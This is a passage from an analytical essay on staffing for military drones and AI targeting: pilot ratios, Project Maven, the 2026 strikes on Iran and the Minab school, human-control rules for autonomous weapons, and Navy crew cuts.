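saving = (1 − share needing their own pilot) × (1 − 1 ÷ aircraft per pilot)

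| Share of aircraft needing their own pilot | Saving at 2 per pilot | At 3 per pilot | At 4 per pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 67% | 75% |
| 10% | 45% | 60% | 68% |
| 25% | 38% | 50% | 56% |
| 50% | 25% | 33% | 38% |
| 75% | 13% | 17% | 19% |

The 10 percent row almost exactly matches the simulation, which suggests that about a tenth of the simulated aircraft needed their own pilot. If half the aircraft need their own pilot, no ratio can save more than half the pilots, and a ratio of four aircraft per pilot saves less than a ratio of two does when only a tenth need their own.

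Using an average share in this formula overstates the saving, because the Air Force has to staff for busy times. Suppose each of 50 patrols is busy 10 percent of the time, independently. On average five are busy, but the Air Force would need to cover nine busy patrols to have enough pilots 95 percent of the time. With one pilot for each busy patrol and one for every two of the rest, it would need 30 pilots on duty, a saving of 40 percent instead of the 45 percent the average implies. Patrols over the same battle tend to become busy together, which would reduce the saving further.

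### Counting everyone on the patrol

The briefing and the simulation count only pilots. About ten of the roughly 170 people on a patrol are pilots, so halving their number removes five posts, or 3 percent of the total. Across 50 patrols, cutting the number of pilots from 570 to 250 removes 320 of about 8,500 posts. Automating half the patrols as well brings the saving to 420 posts, or 5 percent.

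In the simulation, giving each pilot two aircraft saves 4.5 posts per patrol, and giving each pilot four saves 6.7. Going from two to four would save about two more people out of 170, but would halve the pilot attention available for each aircraft on a quiet mission.

Deptula's briefing makes the same omission in an example about harbor cranes. A conventional harbor has four operators per crane, while an automated one has one operator for six cranes, which the briefing calls a 24-fold increase in efficiency. That figure leaves out the people who maintain the software and positioning equipment the automated cranes depend on.

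Both the simulation and the Predator stations of 2005 kept one sensor operator for each aircraft. If each sensor operator also covered two aircraft, the saving would double to ten posts per patrol, or 6 percent, but each operator would have to watch two cameras.

Small improvements in maintenance or exploitation could save as many posts as a higher ratio. *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), by the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, charts the staff behind each patrol. Time's *Manning Unmanned Systems* gives the chart's Predator figures as 76 maintainers and 52 people in exploitation. Cutting maintenance staff by 7 percent, or exploitation staff by 10 percent, would save about as many posts as halving the number of pilots.

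Pilots matter to the Air Force out of proportion to their share of posts. They cost more than most of the other personnel, so halving their number would save nearly 5 percent of a patrol's personnel cost. The service also struggled to find enough of them for most of the 2010s. But each aircraft would still have needed a sensor operator, so the shortage of sensor operators would have limited how many extra patrols the freed pilots could fly.

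A higher ratio saves a much larger share of the staff when a drone needs few people besides its operators. The Defense Science Board described small drones that often needed two soldiers, one to fly and one to watch the video. It argued that existing software could replace the pair with one part-time operator handling several drones.

### Where the work goes

The Defense Science Board wanted the military to use more autonomy, and expected autonomy to let one operator manage several vehicles. But it warned against the "Substitution Myth", the idea that a machine can replace a person without changing anyone else's work. Software that flies an aircraft creates work for the people who write, test and support it, and more aircraft in the air produce more data for people to interpret.

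According to the board, the growth in Predator data increased the number of analysts by 30 percent. Only 5 percent of the data reached soldiers on foot. Letting each pilot keep more cameras in the air will add to the analysts' work unless software also takes over some of the interpretation.

People also have to maintain the autonomy software. Manufacturers owned the control software on most of the military's unmanned systems, so the Pentagon had to go to them for every improvement. The board wanted the government to own the software and to hire and keep its own specialists in AI and software engineering. The U.S. Air Force's Flight Plan predicted that between 2025 and 2047 personnel costs would "shift from operations, maintenance, and training to design and development". Some of that work would probably go to contractors, who do not count toward the Air Force's authorized strength.

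Testing also becomes harder. Testers traditionally run a planned scenario and compare the result with a written specification, but the board pointed out that they cannot list every situation autonomous software might meet or every response it might produce. It called for better simulations, new testing methods and testers trained in robotics and AI. The military had not completed formal operational testing of any unmanned, autonomous system before fielding it, so some of this work was already overdue.

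Autonomous systems often worked poorly when troops used them in ways the designers had not planned for. The board found that the usual response was to add people.

Sharing pilots does little to reduce network costs, which depend mainly on how much data the aircraft send. In 2009 Air Force planners estimated that commercial satellite capacity cost about $40,000 per megahertz per year, or roughly $25 million a year for 50 patrols. They thought formation flying might eventually reduce the capacity needed, because only one drone would need the link during parts of a flight.

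The extra work does not necessarily cancel the saving, because a single software team can support the whole fleet, while the number of pilots grows with each patrol. At the Congressional Budget Office's median cost for an officer, halving the pilots for 56 patrols would save about $50 million a year. The Air Force would save money overall if the additional software, testing and network support cost less than that. The 2009 briefing and the simulation include none of these costs, so their percentages cannot show whether there would be a net saving.

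### Has anyone measured a saving?

An audit would have to compare total staffing, including contractors and software staff, before and after the change for the same number of patrols. The briefing and the simulation are forecasts of a change the Air Force did not make, so auditors had no fleet-wide saving to check. The Air Force was back to one crew per aircraft by May 2009, two months before the briefing, which projected multi-aircraft control for 2012. In 2014 its *RPA Vector* still listed multi-aircraft control among the technologies the service wanted to improve.

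The Defense Science Board recommended training that would "validate projected manning efficiencies". The 2005 test with four Predators came closest to measuring those efficiencies, but it counted the people at the controls during a few flights, not the posts a squadron would need.

Automatic takeoff and landing is a partial check on such forecasts because the Air Force adopted it. The board wrote in 2012 that the technology could cut the cost of operating the Predator by 30 percent, but the launch crews it replaced were only about 4 percent of a patrol's staff. The board was estimating cost, not posts, so fewer crashes and smaller deployments could explain some of the difference. Even so, a large forecast cost saving is poor evidence that staffing will fall by a similar amount.

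### Smaller budgets or more patrols

In 2009 the Air Force was planning to fly more patrols, not to cut pilot posts. Deptula's briefing reserved part of each new station's capacity for surges, and the Flight Plan discussed the satellite capacity needed for up to 81 patrols in fiscal 2016.

Demand kept growing faster than staffing. The Defense Science Board reported that the original plan was for 20 patrols, but demand had reached 85. General Larry Spencer, then the Air Force's vice chief of staff, said the service had been flying 65 patrols with resources for 55, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

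Air Combat Command wanted $3 billion over five years to double the number of pilots and sensor operators, along with 75 more Reapers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Don’t Fear the Reaper* (2016). Less than seven years earlier, the Air Force had projected that it could cut the number of pilots by more than half.

Using the freed pilots for more patrols would greatly increase the total staff. If the same 500 pilots flew 100 patrols instead of 50, each new patrol would still need about 160 other people, and the total would rise from 8,500 to 16,500. If the Air Force had to keep the total at 8,500, halving the number of pilots on the existing patrols would free 250 posts, enough for only one more patrol.

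Cutting posts would be easier now than in 2009, because the Air Force is short of Reapers rather than pilots. But the 500 replacement aircraft it wants by 2032 could support 125 patrols. Even at five pilots per patrol, that would take 625 pilots, more than the 560 that the 56 patrols of May 2026 need at ten pilots each. Neither figure allows for breaks from combat.

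## Replacing intelligence analysts with software

Pilots make up only about 6 percent of the staff behind a patrol, while between a third and nearly half, depending on the count, work in exploitation. Software that did exploitation work could therefore save far more posts than sharing pilots between aircraft. The Pentagon has used AI for part of this work since 2017, first to count objects in drone video and later to propose targets. No published count shows how many analyst posts AI has removed. Writers usually quote a figure from Army exercises, in which about 20 people matched a targeting operation that had involved more than 2,000.

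### Too much video to watch

In November 2010 General James Cartwright, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said he needed 19 analysts to process the video from one Predator. He said he would need 2,000 with next-generation sensors, which combine many cameras to cover an area the size of a city (The Washington Times, 2010).

Cartwright did not say whether 19 meant the people on duty at once or the total across all shifts. A total of 19 would keep four or five people on duty around the clock, fewer than the seven on The Guardian's video crew. Having 19 on duty at once would take about 80 people, nearly all of the 95 exploitation staff The Guardian counted, so 19 is more likely the total.

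The figure of 2,000 analysts per patrol was a projection of how many people it would take to follow everything the new sensors could see. At that rate, the 50 patrols of fiscal 2011 would have needed 100,000 analysts. The early sensors required fewer. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Reaper Harvest* reported that Gorgon Stare, a wide-area sensor for the Reaper, would let an aircraft produce ten video streams instead of one. At 19 analysts per stream, each aircraft would need 190 analysts, still more than the whole staff of an ordinary patrol.

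The Air Force added people. In July 2012 Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Will the Air Force Drown in Data?* cited a RAND report recommending that the service expand its exploitation force, because the volume of video was growing faster than the number of patrols. Smithsonian magazine's *The Intel Net* reported that about 6,000 people staffed the service's ground stations across 27 sites.

Cartwright also thought the work itself was "a waste of manpower". Analysts stared for hours at what he called "Death TV", waiting for something to move. Noah Shachtman, then a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told The Washington Times that 90 percent of the footage would be useless but that nobody knew in advance which 10 percent would matter. Software that discards dull footage to save time is therefore safe only if it keeps the footage that somebody needs to see.

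### Project Maven

Robert Work, who had predicted in *20YY* that personnel costs would push the military toward unmanned systems, approved Project Maven in April 2017 as deputy secretary of defense. Marine Colonel Drew Cukor led the project. According to Lawfare, a colleague of Cukor's had paid a startup $120,000 to train an AI model on unclassified drone videos. The model put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared, which impressed Work.

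Allen (2017) described the work Project Maven was meant to ease. Analysts counted cars, people and activities on a screen, then typed the counts into a spreadsheet or slide. A team working 24 hours a day could analyze only a fraction of one drone's data. Outside experts had advised the Pentagon to start with a narrow problem in which lives were not at stake and occasional failures would not be disastrous, and counting objects seemed to qualify. People had to label more than 150,000 images by hand for the software to learn from. The first algorithms reached analysts in early December 2017.

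Allen did not expect the Pentagon to cut staff, because he thought the thousands of people working on drone video would have plenty of more valuable analysis to do once software did the counting. Savings on salaries would then not cover the project's cost of about $70 million. Cutting 630 enlisted analysts, about a tenth of the staff at the Air Force's ground stations, would have recovered roughly that amount in a year. A Reaper patrol still took "over 150" people in September 2023, nearly six years after the first algorithms arrived.

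The software also made too many mistakes to work unchecked. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data published in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30 percent. Newer models have probably improved on this, but at 60 percent accuracy, analysts still have to check every label even if they no longer have to search the video.

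### From a detection to an approved strike

Google, an early partner, left Project Maven in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over as the main company involved. The Maven Smart System that grew out of the project covers much more than video. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* and other accounts describe the main steps:

1. The system gathers data from drones, satellites, radar, intercepted communications and other sources. The version at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources in 2024.
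2. Computer-vision models search the images and draw a yellow box around anything that looks like a target.
3. An analyst confirms or rejects the label.
4. The software shows the target on a map with friendly forces and civilians nearby. It ranks the aircraft or units that could strike, comparing their distance, fuel and time to arrive.
5. An officer selects an option, and the system sends the request up the chain of command for approval.
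6. After the strike, analysts use the same system to assess the damage.

A language model, until 2026 Anthropic's Claude, lets staff question the data in ordinary English and summarizes documents for them.

Much of the saving comes from automating the work between these steps. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said people used to move detections by hand through eight or nine separate systems. Cukor recalled that analysts spent about 97 percent of their time assembling data and 3 percent analyzing it.

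Putting everyone on one system can also improve supervision. At Uruzgan in 2010, the screeners could type messages to the Predator's crew but could not hear what the crew told the ground force. *In Pursuit of 21st Century Distributed Intelligence Surveillance and Reconnaissance Operations* (Downs, 2011) quotes an Air Force investigator, Brigadier General Robert Otto, who found that the screeners' "adolescents" became "teenagers" and then "military aged males" as the report was relayed. Otto thought the screeners might have prevented the attack if they had heard the radio. A shared display would at least have let the Army captain read their original words.

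### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known estimate of Maven's effect on staffing comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps had developed the system through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Probasco writes that the corps matched the performance of the "time-critical targeting cell" from Operation Iraqi Freedom, the war that began in 2003. That cell, which many people regard as the most efficient in US military history, "benefitted from" more than 2,000 staff, while the corps had roughly 20 people in its cell.

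The study doesn't define performance or give the number of targets, time per target or error rate for either cell. The Iraq cell worked in a war against enemies who hid among civilians. Scarlet Dragon started with simulations and ended with units firing live rounds at practice targets, so a cell could make a mistake without killing anyone.

It is also unclear who counted the staff, because Probasco cites no source for either number. The research team watched one exercise and interviewed members of the corps, Pentagon intelligence officials and contractors, many of whom had helped build the system and had reason to be proud of it. CSIS calls the comparison the most striking public measure of Maven's productivity, but it is quoting Probasco and did not count the staff itself.

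The wording suggests that the two totals cover different people. The 20 were "in" the corps's cell, while a cell could have "benefitted from" 2,000 people who worked elsewhere. Counting the corps's supporters the same way would add software staff from at least 21 companies, and perhaps as many as 70. It would also add the people who label training images, operate the satellites and maintain the military's target lists. Some of these people serve many units, so only a share of them would count toward the corps's total. If that share came to 180 people, the total would be 200, still only a tenth of the Iraq figure. The software almost certainly saves a lot of labor, but the hundredfold saving is not a reliable basis for deciding how many posts to cut.

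Army leaders wanted units to go faster still and make 1,000 good decisions an hour, each one choosing or dismissing a target. A cell of 20 people making all of those decisions would have 72 seconds of staff time for each. Many dismissals, such as a tractor in a yellow box, would take only a glance, but 72 seconds is not long enough to find out who is inside a building.

### The pace of the Iran war

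US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on February 28, 2026. CSIS describes this as ten times what was possible before the Maven Smart System. O'Connor reports that the total had reached 13,000 by the end of the first month, an average of about 430 a day.

People still had to approve the targets. *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a Washington Post story published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, reports that legal advisers review each proposed target and a three-star commander usually signs off on it. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that humans would "always make final decisions on what to shoot and what not to shoot".

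There is no published figure for how many people checked the targets. The table shows the staff time available per target for three possible numbers of staff, assuming that everyone worked 12 hours a day only on that day's targets.

| People working on targets | Staff time per target at 1,000 a day | At 430 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 minutes | 33 minutes |
| 200 | 2.4 hours | 5.6 hours |
| 2,000 | 24 hours | 56 hours |

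This time has to cover everyone involved, including the lawyer, the officer who selects the weapon and the commander. Twenty is the size of one Army cell, so it is probably too low for a whole war. The number may well have been in the hundreds or thousands, especially if Israeli staff are included.

The table leaves out work done before the war, when analysts prepared many of the targets. The Israeli military said the two countries had spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites. By March 11 they had struck about 8,900 targets between them, so even 9,000 hours would come to about an hour per target. The phrase is vague, and it probably doesn't include the decades US analysts spent compiling possible targets in Iran, though that older work is useful only if somebody checks that it is still correct.

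### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a missile strike destroyed an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor gives a toll of 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Iranian state media put it at 182. The building had once belonged to a naval base. Satellite images show a wall between it and the base from 2015, separate entrances by early 2016, and a play area by 2017.

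The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an American analyst flagged the changes in 2019, but the note never reached the people choosing targets because the systems were not connected. More analysts would not have solved that problem.

The military had another chance to catch the error. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays CNN's finding that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated warnings to recheck outdated intelligence. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* reports that senior commanders bypassed these warnings for "expediency" because they were rushing to provide targets for the start of the war. If CNN's sources are right, commanders gave the strike the required approval but skipped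 the check needed to make that approval meaningful.

The role of AI is less certain. Press reports cited by O'Connor blame over-reliance on it, along with the old intelligence and the ignored warnings. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, argues that people made the mistake. The naval compound had probably been on a US target list for years, and human reviewers normally recheck such targets 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, September 2026).

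The published evidence points more strongly to human neglect than to a software error. But software that works as designed can still make neglect more dangerous, because the faster a military can turn database entries into strikes, the more entries people have to check for outdated information in the same few days. The Washington Post's sources said that Maven suggested and ranked targets and supplied their coordinates, and that older targets may not have been vetted again because of the campaign's speed and scale.

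An investigator from outside Central Command submitted findings to the command in April, but the Pentagon had not released them by November 26. In September a UN fact-finding mission said it had reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had struck the school and that the attack was a war crime, according to Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). Until the Pentagon publishes the investigator's findings, outsiders cannot tell how many people reviewed the target or how long they spent on it.

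### Whether analysts use the time for harder checks

Supporters of Maven reply that software takes over the tedious work and leaves analysts more time for judgment. CSIS argues that the software can speed up targeting decisions without making the analysis less rigorous. Cukor's percentages are a rough recollection, but they help test this claim. If analysts used to spend 3 percent of their time on analysis and software raised that share to 30 percent, which seems achievable, the same staff could handle ten times as many targets with no less analysis of each.

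The reply fails if the Pentagon also cuts the staff as far as the Army comparison suggests. If 2,000 people spend 3 percent of their time on analysis, they do as much of it as 60 full-time analysts. A cell of 20 could do only a third as much, even if software did all the other work. Each target would get less human attention even if the pace stayed the same.

Software can also do some of the checking, such as comparing new satellite images with old ones and flagging a new wall or entrance. Albergotti notes that even an internet search could have revealed the school. This is a good argument for using more AI to check targets. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries seldom get AI tools designed to protect civilians because they do not often ask for them.

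In Iran, commanders used the extra capacity mainly to strike more targets. The Pentagon sent more analysts to vet them as the war went on. But Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut by 90 percent the teams that help commanders avoid civilian casualties, Michigan Public (2026) reported. Those teams check that targets are military and help draw up lists of places not to strike, including schools. By early July, the military had not ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike, Cohen reports. One US official said the separate investigation was meant to replace it.

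The military could probably have found enough people to recheck the first day's targets if commanders had been willing to wait for the results. If comparing a site with recent images and searching public records takes half an hour, 42 analysts could check 1,000 sites in one 12-hour shift. If each site takes four hours, the job needs about 330 analysts for a day, or half as many for two days. The Air Force alone once had some 6,000 people at its ground stations, although not all of them could do this work, and a wartime target list is longer than the first day's strikes.

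## What rules on human control say about staffing

A control standard is a law, directive or policy that sets out what human judgment or control the use of force requires. The published American and British standards and the texts that governments have negotiated in Geneva do not limit how many aircraft one operator may control. They also do not set a minimum number of people or amount of time for a decision to strike. The published standards therefore do not determine whether 20 people or 2,000 should have checked the first day's targets in Iran, though classified rules of engagement may be stricter.

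### The US directive on autonomous weapons

The main American standard is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. It covers weapons that can select and attack targets on their own, and weapons that use software to help an operator do so. The revised directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), requires both kinds to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the Pentagon for leaving the phrase as unclear as it had been in 2012, and the Arms Control Association made the same point.

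According to Lawfare, the directive only determines which weapons need an extra review, although many people, including some in the Pentagon, think it bans some. The review mainly covers autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve such a weapon before formal development, and a similar group must approve it again before the military fields it. They check, among other things, that the design, training and doctrine allow appropriate human judgment. They could therefore reject a weapon because too few people would supervise it, but they don't have to set a ratio of people to weapons.

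A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. The number of operators is not on that list, so if the Pentagon approved an autonomous armed drone with one operator per aircraft and later gave each operator four, that change alone would not require a new review.

Commanders must, however, use a weapon in a way that is consistent with its testing, operator training, doctrine and approval. If a service tested a drone with one operator per aircraft and wrote that ratio into its doctrine, a commander who gave each operator four aircraft in the field would probably be breaking the directive. But the service could rewrite the doctrine and retrain the operators.

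The directive's best basis for a staffing limit is its glossary, which defines "failure" to include human error and faulty interaction between people and machines. Designers have to make failures less likely, and an operator too busy to stop a mistaken attack would presumably count as one. The directive also makes a senior official responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability for the autonomous software. It has no matching threshold for the operator's workload, although researchers have been measuring workload for decades.

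### What the directive leaves out

An ordinary Reaper strike may fall largely outside the directive, which excludes munitions that an operator guides by hand, such as laser-guided ones. A Reaper's sensor operator guides its missiles with a laser. The directive also does not cover unarmed aircraft. Giving each Reaper crew three aircraft might therefore raise no question under the directive unless the new control software took over part of the targeting.

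The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic points out that the directive also does not bind the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad.

Targeting software such as the Maven Smart System is harder to classify, because it proposes targets but does not fire. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* discusses treating the whole "kill chain", the sequence of steps that leads to a strike, as a weapon system. That would require a new definition and would make the people who check targets part of the system under review. Reviewers would then have more reason to ask how many people do that work.

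The directive covers weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected, and certain supervised defenses against incoming attacks, but exempts them from the senior review. For urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review, but not the requirement for appropriate human judgment. The Emerging Technology Observatory lists a legislative provision that would require the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver within 30 days. The notice would have to state the reason, the system and the expected duration, but not the number of people supervising the system.

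### One operator or ten

The directive classes an autonomous weapon as "operator-supervised" if its operators can stop an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The definition sets no minimum number of operators.

One example is the C-RAM, which shoots down rockets and mortar shells before they hit a base. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* notes that it can fit several of the Pentagon's definitions, depending on its mode. If it fires automatically at incoming shells while an operator supervises, it doesn't need the senior review.

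Suppose a base has ten automatic guns. Each gun displays its target for 20 seconds before firing, and an operator needs 8 seconds to check the target and cancel the shot if something is wrong. One operator can check two targets in that time, so if ten appear at once, eight guns fire without a check. Ten operators could check them all. The guns, the cancel button, the training and the design that the Pentagon would assess are the same in both cases. A strict reviewer could reasonably read the definition to mean that an operator with ten targets has no real ability to intervene, but the directive does not require that reading.

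A shot the operator hasn't checked does little harm if the target really is a mortar shell. But if the same operator supervised ten armed drones attacking vehicles, some of the vehicles the operator hadn't checked might be carrying civilians.

The directive offers better protection when an attack does not go as planned. A weapon that cannot finish within the time and area its commander intended must stop or get further input from an operator, so if the operator is busy, the attack is delayed rather than carried out unchecked. Requiring every weapon to wait for a person would make a high ratio of aircraft to operators much less dangerous, though it would not limit that ratio.

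### Revising the American rules

The Pentagon may soon replace the 2023 directive. On June 5, 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. By early December, three months after the deadline, the Pentagon did not appear to have published a new version.

The memorandum requires military AI to be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor what a system does and take corrective action, but it does not address how many systems one person may monitor. It also directs agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a rapid revision could put US troops and allies at risk. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce that risk if it shortened testing or restricted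 human judgment.

The Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate*, an opinion article from the week of the deadline, argued that better definitions would not be enough and called for "hardcoding human control". Building a control into the software would prevent a hurried commander from skipping it. But someone would still need enough time to consider each request for approval.

Congress may write the standard into law. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the defense bill the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June would make "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the existing review process legal requirements. Autonomous weapons would have to allow supervision, include a way to intervene or stop an attack, and give their controllers adequate data. The House committee's version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon.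 Liang mentions no limit on systems per operator in either bill.

The Senate bill would also require records of the data and logic behind each choice of target, and a central file of failures and near misses. These records could later show that a weapon had chosen badly. If they also included how many systems the operator was supervising and how long they looked at each target, investigators could check whether staffing had contributed to the error. This small addition to the bill would not require Congress to choose a ratio of systems to operators.

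All of these rules need people to enforce them. According to Liang, the Pentagon has proposed cutting its operational testing office's budget by two-thirds. The Pentagon's responsible AI office had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*).

### British policy

*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the British Ministry of Defence's policy on military AI, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That involvement can mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting its limits in advance.

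The second option makes it hard to define a minimum number of supervisors. If an officer restricts a weapon to one type of target in one area for one hour, the human judgment comes before the launch, and there may be nobody watching during the attack. A staffing rule for such a weapon would have to cover the planning, for example by requiring a certain number of people or a certain amount of time to check the area for civilians. British policy contains no such requirement.

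### The Geneva talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for 13 years, under a UN treaty on conventional weapons. In a 2023 report, they agreed by consensus that states should train the people who use such weapons and, when necessary, limit the types of targets a weapon can engage and the duration, area and scale of its operation. In 2025 the chair of the talks circulated drafts that called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This phrase combines the American and British wording and is no more precise than either about staffing.

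On November 21, 2026, the governments agreed to hold further talks to develop new rules within two years, but did not decide whether the rules would be legally binding. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The agreement included no firm commitment to restrain the weapons, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The talks work by consensus, so any of the three opponents could also block a numerical limit on staffing.

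### Proposals that come closer to a staffing rule

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the International Committee of the Red Cross tried to make human control more concrete in 2020. In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) proposed three kinds of measures:

- limits on the weapon itself, such as its targets and how long and over what area it operates
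- controls on the place where the military uses it, such as keeping civilians out
- arrangements that let a person supervise the weapon and intervene

The third kind comes closest to a staffing rule, because supervision depends on the operator's attention. The researchers also discussed why supervisors fail, including a tendency to trust a machine too readily, but did not set a maximum number of weapons per person.

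In 2021 the Red Cross recommended that governments adopt binding rules with similar limits, including on the scale of a weapon's use. A limit on scale could restrict how many attacks a weapon makes before a person has to authorize more. That would reduce the operator's workload for each weapon, but it wouldn't limit how many weapons the operator has. If each weapon could make three attacks an hour, an operator with one weapon would have 20 minutes for each attack, while an operator with ten would have two minutes. To ensure enough time for each attack, a rule would also have to limit attacks per operator.

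### How civil aviation handles the ratio

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, generally prohibits a person from flying more than one small civilian drone at a time, and a visual observer from watching more than one. An inspector can check compliance by counting people and aircraft. Companies that want to exceed these limits, such as those that stage light shows with hundreds of drones, must convince the FAA that their method is safe to get a waiver.

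In August 2025 the FAA proposed separate rules for routine flights beyond the operator's sight. Software would do most of the flying, while a "flight coordinator" would stand ready to intervene. For these flights, the proposal dropped the limit of one drone per person and capped fleet sizes instead of setting another fixed ratio. A company with a permit to deliver packages, for example, could have at most 100 active drones. Inspectors could easily audit that number, but the cap would allow the company to use one coordinator or 20 for the same fleet.

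The FAA's proposal suggests that limiting each operator to one aircraft becomes hard to defend once the aircraft can fly themselves. But this civil example supports higher ratios of aircraft to operators for flying more than for strikes, because a delivery drone that loses its supervisor can usually land or turn back, while a missile strike on the wrong car cannot be undone.

### Whether to set a number

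The case for leaving numbers out is that tasks and automation vary too much for a single ratio. The US government told the Geneva talks in 2018 that "appropriate" was a flexible term because no one level of human judgment suits every situation. The experiments by Porat and colleagues support this. A limit of three drones per operator would leave someone who only monitors their technical systems idle most of the time, while a limit of 15 would be dangerously high for someone running their missions and cameras.

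A fixed number also goes out of date as software improves, and a commander under a mass attack may not have enough people to comply with it. A large staff does not guarantee good judgment either, as the Uruzgan strike showed.

Without a staffing number, though, violations of the rule are hard to prove. An auditor can't count "appropriate levels of human judgment" the way they can count operators and aircraft. GAO could measure the shortage of drone crews against the Air Force's standard crew ratio, even though the ratio had not prevented the shortage. A number also makes exceptions visible, since somebody has to approve each one.

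The Air Force's minimum of ten crews per patrol is the closest thing to a published staffing limit for armed drones. Taken literally, it would remove most of the reason to give each crew a second aircraft, because ten crews covering two patrols would be five crews per patrol, half the minimum. The Air Force wrote the rule to limit working hours, not to protect human judgment, and it can change the number itself.

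Differences between tasks are a strong objection to a universal ratio but a much weaker one to a limit for a particular task. The US military already has such a rule for nuclear weapons, requiring at least two authorized people to be present whenever anyone has access to one. McGrogan and Schneider suggested another in their thesis on Predator pilots, where they ruled out strikes by a pilot who was controlling other aircraft. A rule based on their work could let a pilot oversee several drones in transit or on quiet surveillance but require one pilot and one sensor operator per aircraft once a commander considers a strike.

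Such a rule would remain relevant as autopilots improve, because it would apply to the decision to strike, not the flying. Auditors could check compliance against control-station logs. The rule would not cover the analysts and lawyers who check targets. For them, a minimum time per target might work better than a ratio. A single minimum would not suit every case either, since a missile launcher in open desert takes less checking than a building in a town. The Pentagon could set different minimums for different kinds of target and record every strike where checking took less time than required.

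## Cases where staff were cut or stretched under an unchanged standard

A minimum number of people, or of minutes per target, is worth having only if officials would otherwise cut the staff who apply a rule without changing the rule. The US Navy did roughly that to its warship crews in the 2000s, and the Pentagon did it to two of its oversight bodies in 2025. Israeli intelligence officers have described something similar in Gaza, with the army approving far more targets and spending very little time on each. On American railroads, by contrast, a federal rule limits how far companies can cut train crews.

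### Smaller crews on US warships

The Navy decides how many sailors a ship needs by estimating the work on board and the productive hours each sailor can give in a week. In 2001 it began "optimal manning" to save money by running ships with fewer people. GAO's 2010 audit *Military Readiness* found that between fiscal 2001 and 2009 the number of enlisted sailors required on cruisers and destroyers fell by about 20 percent, and actual crews by about 16 percent. If the work had stayed the same, each remaining sailor would have had 19 percent more to do. The Navy had analyzed sailors' tasks and run pilot tests, so it may have removed some of the work too.

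Part of the drop came from a change in how the Navy calculated the crew a ship needed. In 2002 it raised its standard workweek from 67 productive hours per sailor to 70, which reduced the required crew on paper by up to 4 percent, though the amount of work stayed the same.

According to GAO's *Navy Force Structure* (2017), higher maintenance costs offset the savings on personnel. GAO (2017) wrote in a separate article that the experiment "backfired", with maintenance costs rising by tens of millions of dollars and the condition of ships getting worse. Smaller crews cannot explain all of the increase, because costs for most types of ship kept rising after optimal manning ended in 2012. But the Navy itself had concluded by 2010 that the cuts had harmed readiness, according to WTKR's *Government watchdog says Navy needs to address ship manning* (2017), and the Navy later restored part of the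 crews.

Sailors' hours remained long. According to Navy Times (2017), all 12 crews that GAO interviewed for its 2017 audit said they were overworked in port, where training and leave took people off the ship. The Navy was not measuring the workload in port because it assumed there was always more work at sea. In a 2020 survey for GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2021), an estimated 14 percent of officers had slept seven hours or more a day on their latest deployment, and 67 percent had slept five or less.

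In 2017 two destroyers, the USS Fitzgerald and the USS John S. McCain, collided with merchant ships in separate accidents that killed a total of 17 sailors. gCaptain, a shipping news site, says the Navy's practice of assigning too few sailors contributed. According to GAO's *After 2017 Collisions, What is the Navy Doing to Reduce Sailor Fatigue*, the Navy found that overwork, fatigue and poor training all played a part. At the U.S. House of Representatives' *Navy Readiness* hearing that year, the chair asked whether a fleet of only 277 ships had been working at too high a pace.

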